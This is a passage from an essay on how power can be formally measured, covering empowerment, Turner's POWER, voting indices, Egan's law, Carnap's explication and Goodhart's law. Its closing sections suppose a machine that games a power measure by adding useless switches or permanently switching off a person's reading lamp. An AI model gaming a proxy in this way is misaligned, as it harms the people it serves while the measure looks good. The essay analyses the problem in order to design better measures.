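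They use a broken thermostat to illustrate the problem with goals. If it always sets the room to 20 degrees, we could say that doing so is its goal. We could equally say a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. To dismiss these goals as trivial, we need a further principle, such as attributing goals only where this helps to explain or predict what something does. Similarly, we can call a fixed rule adaptive because its output changes with its input, or not adaptive because the rule itself never changes.

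Abel and colleagues conclude that these choices are arbitrary, though they acknowledge that they have neither a precise definition of a frame nor a formal proof. Their examples support the weaker claim that more than one choice is possible. Whether Bohr's stick counts as part of the agent, for instance, depends on the activity, which gives us a reason to draw the boundary in one place rather than another.

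Their argument is a smaller problem for power than for agency, because people who ask about power usually have a particular person or group in mind. But it does apply to the formulas, since anything, even the speck of dust, gets an empowerment value once someone labels some of its movements as actions.

### Actions the agent doesn't take

Every measure of power depends on what would follow from actions the agent doesn't take. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the complete state of the hub, including the agent's brain, settles which door the agent will take. On that description, the agent, like the prisoner, has only one possible future.

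Causal models provide a way to ask about the other doors. Suppose the state of the agent's brain, $B$, determines its action, and the action and present state determine the next state:

$$A = g(B), \qquad S' = f(S, A).$$

An *intervention* replaces the first equation with a fixed value, $A = a$, and leaves the second unchanged. We can then work out what happens after each action, even if the agent's brain would never produce some of them. The transition probabilities in a Markov decision process describe where the agent ends up if we intervene to set its action to $a$, whatever it was going to do.

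We still have to choose which variable to set. The prisoner stays in the cell if we set his muscle movements, but he would count as able to be anywhere if we could set his location directly. Suppose a woman at the hub is so afraid of the third door that she can't bring herself to touch it. She can reach three rooms if we set her muscle movements, but only two if we set just her intentions and her fear stops her from acting on an intention to use the third door. Abel and colleagues cite a related result by Kenton and colleagues, whose method for finding agents in causal models gives answers that depend on the model's variables.

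An intervention also seems to interfere with the laws of physics, since the agent's brain was going to produce a different action. One way to make sense of this is to keep the laws the same and imagine a slightly different microscopic state. Many such states fit the description "an agent is standing at the hub", and for each door, some of them lead the agent to it. The agent's alternatives then come partly from the coarse-graining, because only a description that leaves out detail is compatible with more than one action.

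Under laws that are deterministic in both directions of time, a different present state requires a different past. If we counted every microscopic difference, an agent would seem to have as much power over yesterday as over tomorrow. *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* (Ismael, 2023) connects the one-way direction of causation to the low entropy of the early universe. Given that starting point, once we know the present macroscopic state, learning what happens next adds no information about the past. This asymmetry appears only when we group microscopic states into macroscopic ones (coarse-graining), so we need such a grouping even to say that power is directed at the future.

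Some philosophers think that no model of this kind captures real alternatives. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) describes Helen Steward's view that agency itself, even in very simple animals, is incompatible with determinism. On her view, if determinism were true, nothing would be up to the agent at the hub. The measures would still give the same numbers, because they describe how the world responds to each action, not whether the agent could really have chosen it. They would therefore still distinguish the hub from the cell, which both Steward's opponents and her allies would presumably want to do.

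### Control an agent has and control it believes it has

The agent may be wrong about what its actions would do. Wilson and colleagues call empowerment *objective* when we calculate it from the true probabilities of each result, and *subjective* when we use the agent's beliefs about those probabilities. An agent at the hub that wrongly believes every door is locked has 1.58 bits of objective empowerment but 0 bits of subjective. A prisoner who wrongly believes his door is unlocked has 0 bits of objective empowerment but 1 bit of subjective.

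The two values can also agree when the agent's beliefs are badly wrong. An agent at the hub might have a faulty map that always sends it to the wrong room. It believes that it can reach any of the three rooms, and it can, so both values are 1.58 bits. To detect the mistake, we have to compare the room the agent expects behind each door with the room that is there.

In the maze, the agent's empowerment rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits once it visits the cue, because going left and going right then have different expected results. If it goes left or right first, its empowerment falls to 0. Wilson and colleagues say this supports the idea that knowledge is power. They gave the agent correct beliefs about the probabilities, and say that subjective and objective empowerment are therefore the same.

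This is true only if we treat the position of the cheese as random. But the cheese is already on one side when the agent enters. Someone who had put it on the left would say that going left leads to cheese, going right leads to a shock, and visiting the cue leads to a sign pointing left. Those are three different results, so that person would calculate that the agent has 1.58 bits from the start. The cue tells the agent which action has which result, but it doesn't change what any of the actions would do at that moment. As with the scratch cards, a value that looks objective can depend on what somebody doesn't know.

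Wilson and colleagues also distinguish *potential* empowerment, which allows the agent to choose any action, from *actual* empowerment, which allows only the actions it would choose given its preferences. In their football example, a player with the ball can send it in many directions, but in front of an open goal a player who wants to score has only one option. In the maze, an agent that likes cheese always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is always 0. Using actual empowerment to measure power would commit the exercise fallacy, since the footballer could still kick the ball away from the goal.

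They would most like to measure what the agent can actually do, which they call *true* empowerment. This would exclude results that are possible only in principle and those the agent merely imagines. They have no way to calculate it yet. Turner's policy-relative POWER and Heitzig and Potham's capability come closer, because both depend on what would happen if the agent acted on the policies it has, but somebody has to specify those policies.

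### Relative quantities in physics

A quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be physical. Someone who walks forwards at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h has a velocity of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both velocities are objective, and neither is more correct than the other.

We have no general rule for converting an agent's power from one description to another, as we do for velocity. To convert velocities between the train and the ground, we add or subtract 100 km/h, so the difference between two passengers' velocities is the same in both frames. Changing the description can even change which agent has more power, as it does when we start counting the prisoner's lamps.

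Thermodynamic entropy is a closer comparison. In Boltzmann's formula,

$$S = k \log W,$$

$W$ is the number of microscopic arrangements that belong to the same coarse state, and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. If "whole" and "smashed" are the two states of the vase, the smashed state has far more arrangements and so higher entropy. If every arrangement is a state of its own, $W$ is always 1 and the entropy is always 0. *The Arrow of Time* (2009), a physics blog post, says we have to choose a coarse-graining, usually one that fits the observations we can make, but that entropy is "completely objective" once we have chosen it.

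Likewise, once we specify the rooms, the agent and its possible actions, empowerment at the hub is 1.58 bits whoever does the calculation. Entropy and empowerment also both disappear in a complete microscopic description, where every state has zero entropy and a deterministic agent has only one future. Physicists don't conclude from this that entropy is unreal, and we have no better reason to conclude that power is.

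However, physicists have an easier time agreeing on a coarse-graining. They mostly describe a gas using the same few quantities, such as its pressure and volume, and Rovelli's point suggests that this is because we physically interact with the gas through those quantities. Human bodies are similar enough that something like this works for what people can sense and move. It doesn't work for goals, which we needed to treat all the arrangements of a smashed vase as one state. An agent's own goals may be physical facts about its brain, but we can't determine from the agent or its surroundings which goals someone in its position could reasonably have.

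## Must a measure of power agree with ordinary judgement?

Critics of a measure of power usually find a case where the formula gives a prisoner more power than someone who is free to leave, and conclude that the formula is wrong because nobody would judge the case that way. This argument treats ordinary judgement as evidence about power. The LessWrong commenter who hoped to find a definition of power in physics gave a reason for trusting that judgement. We recognise power in a physical world, so a correct physical account of it ought to agree with what we recognise, or "add up to normality", as the commenter put it.

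### Egan's law

Yudkowsky judges theories by a rule he calls Egan's law, "it all adds up to normality", a phrase from Greg Egan's novel *Quarantine* (1992). In *Quantum Non-Realism* (2008), he points out that apples didn't stop falling when Einstein disproved Newton's theory of gravity. He adds that even if apples turned out not to exist, the nonexistent apples would still fall towards the nonexistent ground at 9.8 m/s².

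One reader of that post called the law one of the most dangerous biases they had heard of, because it would keep people from facing a reality that turned out not to be normal. Another answered that the law only requires a theory to get normal events right. A ball dropped from 4.9 metres takes 1 second to land, so relativity would be false if it implied 5.3 seconds.

A month later, Yudkowsky used the phrase to defend a belief about how choices work, which is harder to check than the speed of a falling ball. Some of his readers feared that, if there are many parallel worlds, fastening a seat belt in this one might make another self leave theirs unfastened. He told them that it all adds up to normality and that they should go on making decisions as before.

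The LessWrong wiki page *Adding Up to Normality* defines the property in its title as adding to our understanding without changing what we already know to be true. It extends a weaker version to ethics, where a debate should generally end up explaining why you shouldn't eat babies, not why you should. The weaker version probably suits judgements of power too. We don't measure a president's power directly, but a theory that gave presidents less power than their prisoners would need a very strong justification.

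A forum post with almost the same title, *Adding up to normality*, objects that the law is either false or nearly empty. Its author has often seen a stick bend when it enters a glass of water, but a true theory will deny that the stick bent. Several readers replied that the theory has to explain only why the stick looks bent. The author accepted this but answered that if "normality" covers only how things look, the law can't show that a theory preserves free will, because people might merely seem to have it. Likewise, we can demand an explanation of why presidents seem powerful, but this demand alone doesn't guarantee that they are.

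### From recognising power to defining it

The commenter's argument seems to be this:

1. People can often tell which of two agents has more power.
2. People and the agents they judge are all part of the physical world, so something physical must explain how people can tell.
3. Power therefore has a definition in physical terms.

The first two steps are plausible, though we can be surer that people agree about power than that they are right. But the steps don't fully support the conclusion. They show that some physical difference leads people to judge one agent more powerful than another, but not that it is the same difference every time, or that we could find it by studying the agents alone.

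When people judge how powerful someone is, they might be responding to several quantities at once. People sorting parcels into big and small will usually agree, because bulky parcels tend to be heavy, but they may disagree about a pillow and a dumbbell. Their usual agreement is no reason to think that parcels have a third property, bigness, in addition to volume and weight. Power may be similar. A course reader at the University of Connecticut sets out Pratto's list of what social scientists have meant by the word: freedom of choice, control over other people's outcomes, the ease of turning one kind of power into another, the possibilities that power opens up, and position in a social structure. A billionaire ranks high on all of these, so people can agree that he is powerful without agreeing on which of them matters.

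One could define power as whatever combination of these leads people to call someone powerful. That combination would be physical, since people's brains are physical, but the definition would mainly describe the people judging. It might be long and irregular, and might change as their language changed. The commenter presumably wanted something more like mass or temperature.

Judgements of power may also depend on what the judge cares about. Gardeners recognise weeds reliably, but a botanist who studied only the plants would never discover what makes something a weed, because that depends partly on what gardeners want. Similarly, people dismiss the prisoner's control over the ten lamps because they can't imagine why anyone would care which ones are lit, but they would call him dangerous if ships outside steered by those lamps.

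The commenter's best reply is another suggestion in the same discussion, that the goals we usually see may reflect physical structure, partly because reality selects for some goals over others. Creatures that don't care about food or injury tend to die out. This could explain why people everywhere count locked doors as a loss of power and ignore the positions of dust grains. Power would then have a physical basis, but that basis would include the history of the creatures making the judgement. The suggestion also wouldn't settle cases where people's goals differ, as an archaeologist's and a housekeeper's do over a smashed vase.

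### How much agreement to demand

A theory of power could meet the demand for normality in a weak sense by explaining why people judge as they do. *Reality is weirdly normal*, another post about Egan's law, takes roughly this view. Its author says that his map of the world may be wrong, but that the way the world is must explain why the map looks as it does. By this standard, a defender of empowerment could still rank the prisoner with ten lamps above the agent at the hub, if she explained why nearly everyone disagrees. She might say that people overlook lamps because lamps seldom matter to them. The standard therefore allows any formula whose defenders can explain the common judgements it contradicts.

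Agreement on clear cases is a stricter requirement. Nearly everyone thinks that the agent at the hub has more power than the prisoner, that rewiring the hub so that every door leads to a random room removes this advantage, and that the prisoner's contentment doesn't give him power. These three judgements rule out the count of possible states, empowerment with a sensor that registers every lamp, and POWER when the only goal is to be in the cell. Several measures remain, including POWER with independent uniform rewards for the five states of the original building, but they disagree about other cases.

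The weakness of this standard is that somebody has to decide which cases are clear, so a theorist can protect a favourite formula by calling every counterexample controversial. One safeguard is to collect judgements from people who have never seen the formula, and to do so before working out what it implies.

The strictest standard requires agreement everywhere. The post about the bent stick reads Egan's law in this way, so that every true sentence in ordinary language has a true counterpart in the theory. If $m$ is the measure, then for any two situations $x$ and $y$,

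$$x \text{ gives more power than } y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad m(x) > m(y).$$

No measure could agree with everyone in this way, because people disagree with each other. Abizadeh and Dowding, for example, can't both be right about the godfather. Even one person's judgements may rule out any measure. Suppose she compares people by asking who is ahead on more counts, and she considers three counts:

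| | Banker | Preacher | Artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | most | least | middle |
| Followers | middle | most | least |
| Freedom to do as they like | least | middle | most |

She will judge the preacher more powerful than the banker, because he has more followers and more freedom. She will also judge the artist more powerful than the preacher, based on money and freedom, and the banker more powerful than the artist, based on money and followers. These judgements form a cycle, so no assignment of numbers to the three people can match them all.

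This standard would also prevent a measure from settling any question that ordinary judgement leaves open. People have no firm opinion about whether an agent gains more from doors that each rule out a room or from doors that each favour one. If a measure has to reproduce that indecision, nobody can learn anything from it. We can therefore sensibly require a measure to agree with ordinary judgement only on clear cases, and only if those cases don't conflict with one another.

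### An experiment on judging power

Okoroafor, Saxe and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering an Intuitive Psychology of Power*, collected judgements of this kind. They asked people which of two players had more power in each of 30 economic games, which are simple situations where the players' choices determine what resources each of them gets. Over three experiments, they compared the answers with three formal models:

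- *Relative Expected Utility* is the difference between the resources that the two players can expect.
- *Relative Control over Resources* is the difference in how much each player controls the other's resources.
- *Relative Choice* is the difference in how many options each player can choose from.

A combination of Relative Expected Utility and Relative Choice best accounted for people's judgements. Okoroafor and colleagues conclude that people consider both who can expect to get what they want and how much control each person has within their environment.

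Relative Choice is the counting measure from welfare economics, applied to two players. Relative Control over Resources is a form of power-over, close to what Dahl had in mind and to what social psychologists mostly study. It is surprising that this one isn't in the winning pair. Some invented games show what each model implies. In the table, "control" is the largest difference that one player could make to the other's money, and each number is Ann's advantage over Bob:

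| Game | Expected money | Control | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann divides ten dollars in whole dollars, and people expect her to keep seven | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| A fixed rule gives Ann nine dollars and Bob one | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann picks one of five envelopes, each of which gives both players five dollars | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ann gets ten dollars and decides whether Bob gets ten or nothing, people expect her to be generous, and Bob picks one of two empty envelopes | 0 | 10 | 0 |

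All three models imply that Ann has more power in the game where she divides the money, so we couldn't use people's answers about that game to decide which model was right. The models give different results for the game where she decides whether Bob gets anything. A model that uses only expected money and options implies that neither player has more power there, although most people would probably say that Ann does. A model that leaves out control over others can still fit people's answers well if such control usually goes together with having more options, as it does when someone divides a sum of money. So the result doesn't show that power-over is irrelevant to how people think about power.

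The role of expected resources is awkward for theorists who separate power from luck. In the game with the fixed rule, Ann does well without being able to do anything, so Barry would call her lucky. If people call her powerful, the ordinary idea of power may include success, however it comes about. But people may also be treating success as evidence of power. Outside the laboratory we seldom see all of someone's options, and people who regularly do well usually have some means of bringing it about. Researchers could test this by telling people that a coin toss had decided which player the rule favoured and seeing whether they changed their answers. If they did, it would be a mistake to design a measure to match their first answers.

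The result gives some support to the idea that people respond to several quantities when they recognise power, but it isn't conclusive, because a single quantity can rise with both expected resources and options. Multi-agent POWER does so if it averages over some goals about money and others about, say, which envelope one opens. The three models didn't include that measure, empowerment or the voting indices. A combination of two predictors also always fits the same data at least as well as either alone, so how much the result matters depends on how well it carries over to new games.

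The experiments compared two people in a game, so they tell us little about the hub and the cell, which have only one agent. More generally, a good model of how people judge power needn't be a good measure of power. People's intuitive physics, for example, is simpler than real physics but works well enough for catching balls. Physicists had to explain why it works, but they didn't have to adopt it as their own theory.

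### Carnap's alternative

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that a good definition could depart from ordinary usage. He called his method *explication*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes it, one replaces an unclear concept with a more exact one for some purpose. One first uses examples to clarify which use of the word one wants to replace. Alfred Tarski, for example, gave a precise account of "true" as it applies to sentences, and didn't try to cover true friends. Carnap then judged the replacement by four criteria, each a matter of degree:

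- *Similarity.* It preserves the intended uses of the old concept.
- *Exactness.* It belongs to a clear and precise system of concepts.
- *Fruitfulness.* It helps people to state laws and to connect the subject with established theories.
- *Simplicity.* It is no more complicated than the other criteria require.

Carnap's example of a justified departure from ordinary usage is the word "fish". It once covered whales, but biologists found it more useful to exclude them. Whales had been a clear case of fish in ordinary judgement, and the change overruled it. That puts Carnap at odds with anyone who would reject a measure of power over a single clear counterexample. However, the new concept still covered trout and cod, and one that left them out would be hard to defend as a concept of fish.

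Carnap also allowed several replacements for one concept. He found that scientists who say evidence confirms a hypothesis may mean either that it makes the hypothesis probable or that it makes the hypothesis more probable than before. Evidence that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8 counts against the hypothesis but leaves it probable. Carnap had confused the two ideas in parts of his own book. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap answered that some of those principles are about one idea and some about the other.

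Ordinary talk of power seems to contain a similar pair of ideas. We may mean the probability that someone would get what they want, or how much trying raises that probability. At the ordinary hub, an agent is certain to get a particular room if it tries for it, and has a 1/3 chance if it picks a door at random. At the rewired hub, the chance is 1/3 whether it tries or not, so the agent has some chance of success but no control. The difference between these two ideas would account for the conflict that Mandelkern finds in the idea of ability. The thought that anyone who does something is able to do it is about success, while the thought that ability requires control is about the difference that trying makes. A theorist who measures the two separately doesn't have to choose between them.

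Carnap noted that scientific concepts often develop from a classification ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") and then to a number ("25 degrees"). Measures of power tend to start with a number. But Pattanaik and Xu's axioms justify only a ranking, and the ratio between two POWER scores changes when we add a constant to every reward. Measuring temperature with numbers is justified because those numbers appear in laws about gases and heat. Turner and colleagues' theorems show that POWER can also appear in general results, but they mostly use comparisons between states rather than the size of the score.

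P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving philosophical problems. Carnap replied that many of these problems arise only because ordinary language is vague, and that a more precise language can show this. Both have a point about power. If someone asks whether a company has too much influence over a town and hears only that the company's channel capacity is 9 bits, she can fairly complain that this doesn't answer her question. But some puzzles about power go away once people say which kind of power they mean.

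Carnap held that no replacement is the correct one, only better or worse for a given purpose. His criteria don't specify how much similarity to give up for greater fruitfulness. A roboticist who uses empowerment to balance a pendulum can reasonably accept less similarity to the ordinary idea of power than someone who wants to compare the power of citizens and their rulers.

### Definitions that survive optimisation

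John Wentworth, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, sets a different standard in *Why Agent Foundations?*. He wants definitions that keep working as intended when someone optimises hard for them, and he calls such a definition the "True Name" of a concept. He tells a story about a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and nails like lumps of steel when they rewarded it for weight. Number and weight had both been reasonable signs of useful output until the factory had a reason to raise them.

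This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a stand-in for something we value stops being a good stand-in once people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as predicting that optimising an imperfect stand-in beyond some critical point makes the true objective worse. A crude measure of power may therefore be good enough for a historian describing a court, but dangerous as a target for a planner or a machine.

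Wentworth gives mutual information, the quantity behind empowerment, as an example of a definition that holds up. Suppose engineers want to ensure that radio signals from a device reveal nothing about the data inside it. Requiring zero correlation between signal and data would not be enough. For example, if the data is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the signal is the square of the data, the correlation is zero because positive and negative values cancel out. Yet the signal shows whether the data is 0, which gives an eavesdropper 0.92 of the data's 1.58 bits. If the engineers instead require zero mutual information, no eavesdropper, however clever, can learn anything about the data from the signal.

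One reader objected that real devices never have exactly zero mutual information, and that nobody could confirm it from a finite sample if they did. Wentworth replied that small errors aren't the problem, as long as they are small everywhere. Suppose a measure $m$ never differs from the true quantity $p$ by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\hat{x}$ be the situation with the highest $m$ and $x^*$ the one with the highest $p$. Then

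$$p(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; m(\hat{x}) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; m(x^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; p(x^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

So someone who maximises the measure gets within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible result. The factory went wrong because number and weight matched usefulness only for the kinds of nail it used to make.

The same quantity can be a reliable measure of one concept and not of another. Zero mutual information captures "nobody can learn anything from this" almost perfectly, but the example of the prisoner's lamps shows that high mutual information doesn't capture "this person can get what they want".

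A reader also suggested that robustness results from having found the right definition rather than making it right, and Wentworth largely agreed. Testing whether a definition keeps working "as intended" requires some idea of the intention. Wentworth's own final test is to show, by proof and experiment, that whatever fits the definition also has the other properties we intuitively expect. His standard therefore conflicts with ordinary judgement less than it first appears to. It still depends on judgement, but about the extreme cases an optimiser would produce rather than the mostly familiar cases used by the standard of normality.

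### The lottery ticket

POWER counts anyone who can buy a lottery ticket as able to win, even though the buyer doesn't know which ticket to choose. Few people would call this a power, even after hearing how the measure works.

Optimising for POWER makes the error worse. Suppose a planner tries to raise the POWER of an agent at the hub by adding a fourth room behind a lock with a ten-digit code that nobody knows. The agent gets one attempt at the code, so its chance of getting in is one in ten billion. Its POWER still rises from 3/4 to 4/5, exactly as if the new door had no lock. With a thousand such rooms, it would be 1003/1004.

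In this case, the measure should change to fit ordinary judgement. Under Carnap's criteria, theorists could still keep ordinary POWER for another purpose, because it is simple, has produced theorems, and describes what a perfectly informed agent could do. For an agent that has to find the code, policy-relative POWER is a better measure because it stays at about 3/4 however many locked rooms the planner adds.

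### The parliament with a party of two

In the parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members, the Banzhaf index gives each party 1/3. Many people expect the small party to have less power, since more seats usually bring more influence. But unlike the judgement about the lottery, this one tends to weaken when people see that the scores are equal because a large party needs a partner just as much as the small one does.

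For power under the voting rule, we should revise our intuition, as people did about whales. The index still agrees with common sense about a voter who decides every outcome and a voter who never affects one. Maximising seats would also be a poor way to gain power. The small party could spend a fortune on growing from 2 seats to 30, taking 14 from each of the others, and its index would still be 1/3.

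There may be something right in the original intuition, however. Suppose one member falls ill and a bill still needs 51 votes:

| Absent member | First large party | Second large party | Small party |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| One from the first large party | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| One from the small party | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

A single absence takes away all of the small party's power, but less than half of a large party's. People who say the small party is weaker may be noticing that its position is less secure. A measure that averaged power over the possible absences would take this into account.

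The index is also robust only as a measure of the power that the voting rule gives each party. If a party insulted the other two so badly that neither would ever vote with it, its index would still be 1/3. Anyone who wanted to maximise a party's actual influence would need a measure that accounts for how the parties behave.

### The board of switches

The person facing four doors and a board of seven switches wants only to get into one of the rooms, but has more empowerment when only the switches work than when only the doors do. Most people would say the person has more power when the doors work. They might say the opposite about someone who wanted to play with the switches, so their judgement depends on the person's goals, while empowerment does not.

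This case is the closest to the nail factory. With $k$ switches, the person has $3 \log_2 (k+1)$ bits over three steps. A machine designed to raise that number could install 1,023 switches and reach 30 bits without opening any doors. The gap between the measure and what people mean by power can grow without limit, so Wentworth's argument about small errors doesn't help. If the purpose is to help the person, the ordinary idea of power should take precedence over empowerment. Empowerment remains useful for controlling a robot's movements, where goals may not be available and the designers choose a sensor that registers only what matters.

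Individual power, with the four rooms as its goals, ranks the doors above the switches. The machine gains nothing by adding switches, but it can now damage anything that isn't on the list of goals without lowering the measure. Suppose one of the switches works the only lamp the person can read by. If the machine turns the lamp off for good to save electricity, the person's individual power stays at 2 bits. The modeller can add reading to the list, but has to know about it before the machine turns off the lamp.
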